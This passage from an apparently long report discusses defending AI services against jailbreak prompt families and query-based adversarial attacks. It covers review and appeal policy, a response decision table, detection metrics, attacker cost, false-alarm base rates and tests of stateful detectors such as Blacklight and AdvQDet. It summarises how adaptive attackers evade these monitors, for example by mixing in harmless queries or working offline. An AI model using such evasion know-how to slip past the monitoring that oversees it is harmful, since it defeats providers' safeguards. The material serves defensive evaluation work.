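A reviewer needs to see the whole family of prompts in order, with the changes marked and each version's verdict beside it, because the latest prompt alone leaves out most of the evidence. It also helps to decide whether to block the family separately from whether to close an account. The reviewer can block a family after judging only whether its versions are attempts to get something forbidden, but closing an account also requires evidence about the person using it, who may only have copied a popular prompt.

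Wrongly flagged users need a way to appeal, as Grab's customers have. Attackers can appeal too and learn from the reply. A provider can say which rule it applied and whether it has restored the account, without revealing the score or the matching version. A different reviewer should judge the content afresh, because a reviewer who only checks for a match will confirm every false alarm caused by a genuine resemblance. After a successful appeal, the provider should remove the user's submissions from the family and can add them, with suitable privacy protection, to the harmless near-misses for the next update.

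Authorised testers produce families that look just like attacks. If the provider exempts them from the filter, they are no longer testing the system that attackers face. It is better to register their accounts in advance, let the filter respond normally and suspend only the automatic bans. The provider should keep their submissions out of the data used to set the thresholds, though confirmed attacks among them are valuable training examples. Registration shouldn't give permanent immunity, because someone could steal a tester's account.

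Reports from friendly outsiders can also speed up a response. Peng and colleagues suggest bug bounties, which pay people for reporting weaknesses. They also expect a provider's own monitoring to work especially well if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use methods similar to those of malicious users. Sangfor's team collects new techniques from customers, internal exercises, research papers and security forums, so it doesn't have to wait for each one to appear in its own traffic.

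### Sharing with other providers

A family that one provider has blocked may continue at another. Sharing fingerprints could warn the second provider, but only if both compute them the same way. Blacklight's codes are unsuitable because of the secret values mixed into them, and embeddings are comparable only if both providers use the same model.

The full text of a jailbreak is more useful than a fingerprint because the recipient can generate variants from it, but it does more damage if it leaks. Providers might therefore share fingerprints widely but share full prompts only with a few trusted partners, after removing personal details.

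When providers share fingerprints of known templates, they can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a harmless template, several services may suddenly refuse it. Each entry should therefore include a date, a reason and a contact who can correct it. A provider that receives an entry can first log matches without blocking them, to see how many ordinary users a block would affect. A match is a reason to review a submission, but not enough to ban its sender.

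### A decision table

In the table below, a margin is small if one of the next few versions could pass. Harm is severe if a single successful answer could cause serious, irreversible damage. Strong evidence of a link means that something besides similar content, such as a shared payment card, connects the accounts to one person or group.

At prompt 12, the invented family has a small margin and only its content links the accounts. If the prompts ask for a forged parking permit, the third row applies. If they ask for a dangerous pathogen, the fourth row applies. If tests on an isolated copy show that the attack is becoming less effective, the defender can treat the case as less urgent.

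| Margin | Possible harm | Weak evidence that the accounts are linked | Strong evidence that the accounts are linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Limited | Keep watching and change nothing visible | Keep watching and count refusals across the accounts |
| Large | Severe | Lower the threshold for the family and ask for a review | Do the same, and ban the accounts if the reviewer confirms an attack |
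| Small | Limited | Lower the threshold and give near-copies a shared rate limit | Do the same, and ban the accounts at random times after review |
| Small | Severe | Refuse every match, hold doubtful answers and review at once | Do the same, and suspend the accounts immediately, with a fast appeal |
| A version has passed | Limited | Block the family and retrain the filter on variants | Do the same, and ban the accounts after review |
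| A version has passed | Severe | Block the family, search for other uses of it, warn other providers and restrict the affected service if the block fails | Do the same, and suspend the accounts immediately, with a fast appeal |

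## Testing whether the defence works

These responses help only if the alarms come early enough and are right often enough. A detector whose alarms are too late and too often wrong can still score well in a published test, because each of the usual measures leaves something out.

### Measures that can disagree

Researchers mostly report some of these five measures:

- the share of attacks detected, meaning attacks with at least one flag before they succeed;
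- the share of attack queries detected, meaning flagged queries out of all the queries the attackers sent;
- the time to detect;
- detections before success, meaning the number of flags an attacker sets off before getting a working sample;
- the false positive rate per request, account or week.

Suppose ten attacks will each succeed at the hundredth query unless somebody stops them. One detector flags only the 95th query of each attack. Another misses two attacks completely but flags every query from the fifth onward in the other eight.

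| | Late detector | Patchy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 100% | 80% |
| Attack queries detected | 1% | 77% |
| Time to detect, leaving out missed attacks | 95 | 5 |
| Time to detect, counting missed attacks at full length | 95 | 24 |
| Average detections before success | 1 | 76 |

If a reviewer shuts down the whole family at the first flag, the late detector stops all ten attacks and the patchy one stops eight. If the service only refuses the flagged queries, the late detector denies each attacker only one answer in a hundred, which will hardly slow anyone down. The patchy one still cuts off eight attackers almost completely. A defender therefore has to know how the service will respond to a flag before choosing a measure.

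Published results disagree in the same way. The Boundary Attack set off 288 flags in Chen and colleagues' tests, but these covered only 2% of its 14,720 queries. In one test by Wang and colleagues, Blacklight first flagged a modified Boundary Attack after about three queries on average, yet the attack succeeded every time. Blacklight refuses flagged queries without closing accounts, so the attacker could continue.

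A detector's false positive rate depends on whether researchers count requests, accounts or weeks. Suppose 10,000 harmless accounts each send 20 requests a week, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, independently of one another. That makes about 200 false flags a week. The detector wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, but about 2% of accounts get at least one false flag in a given week, and practically 100% of weeks contain at least one.

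### What an attacker has to spend

Chen and colleagues' 2019 proposal treats each detection as an expense for the attacker. If the provider closes an account at its first flag, the number of detections before success is also the number of accounts the attacker uses up. They assume that opening an account requires something, such as a fee or a valid phone number, but they don't give a price.

Suppose an account costs $1 and 1,000 queries cost $1.50, as they did on Google's image service in 2019. The attack that Chen and colleagues considered most effective, in which a trained network disguised the queries, set off 97 flags and took 13,400 queries. The attacker pays about $118 for the queries and 98 accounts, of which 97 were closed and one was still open at the end. The attack succeeded 76% of the time, so if a failed try costs as much as a successful one, each working sample costs 118/0.76,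 or about $155.

| Attack | Flags | Queries | Success rate | Cost of one try | Cost of a working sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, unmodified | 288 | 14,700 | 100% | $311 | $311 |
| NES, disguised by a trained network | 97 | 13,400 | 76% | $118 | $155 |
| Attack combining queries with a substitute model | 82 | 8,192 | 14% | $95 | $680 |

The last attack sets off the fewest flags but is by far the most expensive, because it usually fails. The flag counts are averages over successful attacks, so they don't include the accounts that attackers waste on failures.

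The result also depends heavily on the assumed price of an account. At 10 cents each, a working sample from the disguised attack costs about $39, most of it for queries. At $20 each, it costs about $2,600. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can switch accounts at negligible cost, which would make the number of closed accounts almost irrelevant.

Attacks that need fewer queries weaken the measure further. In Wang and colleagues' tests without a defence, the Square Attack needed an average of 17 queries for small pictures. The 2019 detector can't flag an account during its first 50 queries, so one account would usually be enough. The Square Attack uses confidence scores, which Chen and colleagues' attackers didn't have, but the SurFree attack uses only labels and needed 77 queries. The detector could flag that attack once, so the attacker would need two accounts. Part of the drop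 may come from an easier task, since Chen and colleagues' attackers had to produce one particular wrong label.

Delaying bans to hide their cause slightly reduces the number of accounts an attack needs. Chen and colleagues calculate that a delay giving attackers up to 10% more queries per account would lower that number from 97 to about 88.

The measure also applies only to attackers who want to disguise a particular picture. Chen and colleagues' classifier mislabelled 8% of ordinary pictures, so an attacker who would accept any mistake would find one after about 13 tries, without refining anything.

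### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 50 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions. It raises about 47 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

where d is the share of attacks detected, b is the share of sessions that are attacks, and f is the share of harmless sessions flagged.

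Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 32%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 21,000 harmless sessions.

Showing that a detector is this accurate takes a lot of harmless data. If a test of n independent sessions produces no false flags, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A researcher would therefore need about 63,000 sessions with no false flags to show a rate below one in 21,000. Eykholt and colleagues found no false matches among 117,577 landmark photographs or among 4,890 recorded voice commands, but the true rates could still be as high as about 26 per million for the photographs and 600 per million for the voice commands. Both limits apply only to traffic that resembles the test data.

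### Requiring several signals

A defender can reduce false alarms by acting only when two signals agree. Suppose the first signal in the example is similarity to earlier submissions, and the second is a score that drifts towards the threshold in 80% of attacks and 1% of harmless sessions.

| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 47 | 1,000 | 4.5% |
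| Both signals, if they are independent | 38 | 10 | 79% |
| Both signals, if the second also appears in 30% of the sessions wrongly flagged by the first | 38 | 300 | 11% |

The last row is more realistic if the two signals have a common cause. Someone who gradually darkens a photograph and uploads each draft sends near-copies whose scores may also drift. The second signal then adds little, because the behaviour that triggers the first usually triggers both. Signals from different sources, such as content and payment records, probably overlap less than two measurements of the same pictures.

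Defenders can measure the overlap between the two signals' false positives by taking sessions that the first signal flagged and a reviewer judged harmless, then counting how many the second signal also flags. Multiplying the signals' overall false positive rates would give the correct overlap only if the signals were independent.

Requiring both signals also loses nine of the 47 attacks and makes evasion easier, because an attacker has to avoid only one of them. A defender can use the second signal to decide which alarms to review first, without dismissing the rest.

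### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence with existing attacks shows how well it works against people who haven't tried to get around it. Real attackers can read published papers and learn from the defence's verdicts. Chen and colleagues therefore treated their detector's success against unmodified attacks as only a first step, and designed new attacks against the detector. These made it less effective but did not defeat it completely.

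Designers can test a defence only against the attacks they think of, and later researchers thought of others. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that attackers who adapted to earlier stateful defences could reliably defeat them. Li, Zhang and colleagues put the success rate of these attacks at 99% or higher.

Several newer detectors did much better in the same kind of test. Wang and colleagues tried six adapted attacks on two picture collections.

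| Detector | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Average number of queries until the first flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 detector, small pictures only | 86% | 51 |
| Blacklight | 87% | 103 |
| PIHA | 86% | 103 |
| AdvQDet | 0% | 2.9 |

Li, Zhang and colleagues' detector reduced the success rate to about 4%. Lee and colleagues report that their two-phase method withstood this kind of attack.

These results are a real improvement, but the true success rate of attacks against AdvQDet may not be zero. Wang and colleagues used only 100 photographs from the larger collection, and no successes in 100 tries is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. As in their main comparison, they didn't measure how many harmless pictures AdvQDet flags, so the trade-off that Hooda and colleagues studied may explain part of its advantage.

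Wang and colleagues offer two arguments instead of a measurement. They argue that ordinary pictures differ enough for a good encoder to tell them apart. They also suggest that when the service flags a picture, it could repeat the answer it gave for the earlier, similar one. That would tell an attacker nothing new, and most innocent users would still get a correct answer. However, a user whose picture differed in some important detail could get a wrong answer without knowing it.

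An attack designed for older detectors may also be a poor test of a new one. Wang and colleagues tried to address this by giving some attackers AdvQDet's original encoder and others every detail of the finished detector. AdvQDet still flagged both kinds of attack within five queries. The attackers with full knowledge needed roughly 100 times as many queries, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often these attackers would have succeeded if they had continued. An independent team with time to study AdvQDet would provide a stronger test.

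All of these tests used programs that alter pictures. They did not measure how the detectors would perform against people who rewrite prompts, or against attacks that continue for weeks while ordinary users are also sending near-identical inputs.

### The case for monitoring

Eykholt and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers demand too much of defences and too little of attacks. Published attacks often assume unlimited access to an unmonitored model, and knowledge of the defence that a real attacker would have to work to get. A login page locks an account after several wrong passwords, but these studies usually don't limit the attacker's attempts. In three of the four incidents that Eykholt and colleagues reviewed, the service was designed to let outsiders query the model.

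The Square Attack trials described earlier were meant to show how conspicuous ordinary attacks are. Eykholt and colleagues ran the attack 100 times against each combination of classifier (an ordinary one or the hardened one) and detector (Blacklight or one of two simpler ones). The simplest detector raised an alarm when every pixel in a query was close in value to the same pixel in an earlier query. Another used a locality-sensitive hash, which tends to give similar pictures the same code.

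| Detector | Attacks caught, ordinary classifier | Attacks caught, hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel difference | 66 | 76 |
| Locality-sensitive hash | 83 | 92 |
| Blacklight | 76 | 87 |

Even the pixel comparison caught most of the attacks. All three detectors did better with the hardened classifier, probably because the attacks took longer, which gave the detectors more opportunities to catch them. With 100 runs each, the five-point gap between the hash and Blacklight could easily be due to chance.

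The attackers did better when they mixed harmless queries with their own. On the hardened classifier with Blacklight, their successes rose from 13 to 23 at the highest level of mixing reported, although the published results for that level cover only 90 runs. Eykholt and colleagues say that attackers who sent still more harmless queries succeeded almost every time. Sending the extra queries takes more resources, and an attacker who underestimates the detector's memory risks setting off an alarm.

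The experiments simulated one user at a time and didn't include attackers who copy the model with ordinary-looking queries and work offline. Eykholt and colleagues expect adapted attacks like those of Feng and colleagues to be hindered in similar ways, but they didn't test this.

Their results support monitoring as one layer of a defence that gives staff time to react. They give less support for ending tests against attackers who know the defence, because a widely used design can be hard to keep secret. Researchers can report results for both informed and uninformed attackers and say exactly what each group knew.

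### A contest with independent attackers

Microsoft's 2020 malware contest tested defences against outsiders who did not know how the defences worked. Quiring, Pirch and colleagues describe their winning entry, PEberus, in *Against All Odds* (2020). To qualify, a defence had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, flag no more than 1% of harmless files and answer within five seconds. The organisers checked this with files the entrants had never seen.

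Five attackers then tried to get 50 malware samples past three defences. They could change the files however they liked, as long as the malware still worked, and they learned only whether each defence had flagged a file as malicious.

PEberus combined several classifiers, checks for suspicious additions to a file, and a stateful detector. It classified a file as malware if any part flagged it, so an attacker had to evade every part. The stateful detector kept a record of files already classified as malware and flagged new files that closely resembled them.

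| Defence | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| PEberus | 23% |
| Second-placed defence | 58% |
| Organisers' baseline | 94% |

These rates can be used to rank the defences, but not to estimate how often a typical submission would get through. Once a file had evaded at least one defence, the organisers checked whether it still worked, and they calculated the rates only from files that did. The rates therefore exclude attacks that all three defences stopped.

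The attackers' results also varied widely around the average. One team got all 50 samples past PEberus by disguising the malicious code, which PEberus could not uncover because it examines files without running them. Another team's method worked for 18% of the files, and a third approach never worked.

Quiring and colleagues didn't measure how much the stateful part contributed, and it may have had few queries to use. The leading attackers sent only 741 queries, or about 15 per malware sample, because they had first tested their changes on their own models.

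The contest rules also influenced the design. Quiring and colleagues considered having PEberus remember every file, so that it could detect someone sending a series of similar files that all passed. They decided against it because the organisers might send the same harmless files repeatedly, and false matches could have pushed PEberus over the 1% limit on false alarms. That limit is very loose for real use, since a scanner that flagged 1% of a million harmless files would raise 10,000 false alarms.

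### A checklist for judging a claim

- Did the harmless test data include realistic repetition? Camera stills, successive drafts, shared templates and developers' repeated tests all produce near-copies. A collection of unrelated photographs makes almost any similarity detector look accurate.

- Did the attackers spread their work over several accounts and weeks? A detector that remembers only the last day can do very well in a test that lasts an hour.

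- Did the researchers fix the thresholds before they saw the test results? If they tried twenty thresholds and reported the best one, part of its advantage is probably luck.

- Did they use later data that had played no part in the design? Khilar's 17 later weeks are a good example, because traffic changes and a detector can fit the habits of one particular month.

- Do the results cover each type of attack separately? Blacklight's average of 87% in Wang and colleagues' test combines success rates from 37% to 100%. An attacker can choose the method that works best, so the worst result for the defender matters more than the average.

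- What happens when attackers make the versions offline? Monitoring can't detect work that never reaches the service, so the researchers should say what else protects it. Chen and colleagues tested their detector together with a classifier hardened against samples made on other models. In one such attack, hardening reduced the classifier's error rate from 73.8% to 14.4%. But its error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%, a cost that falls on every user.
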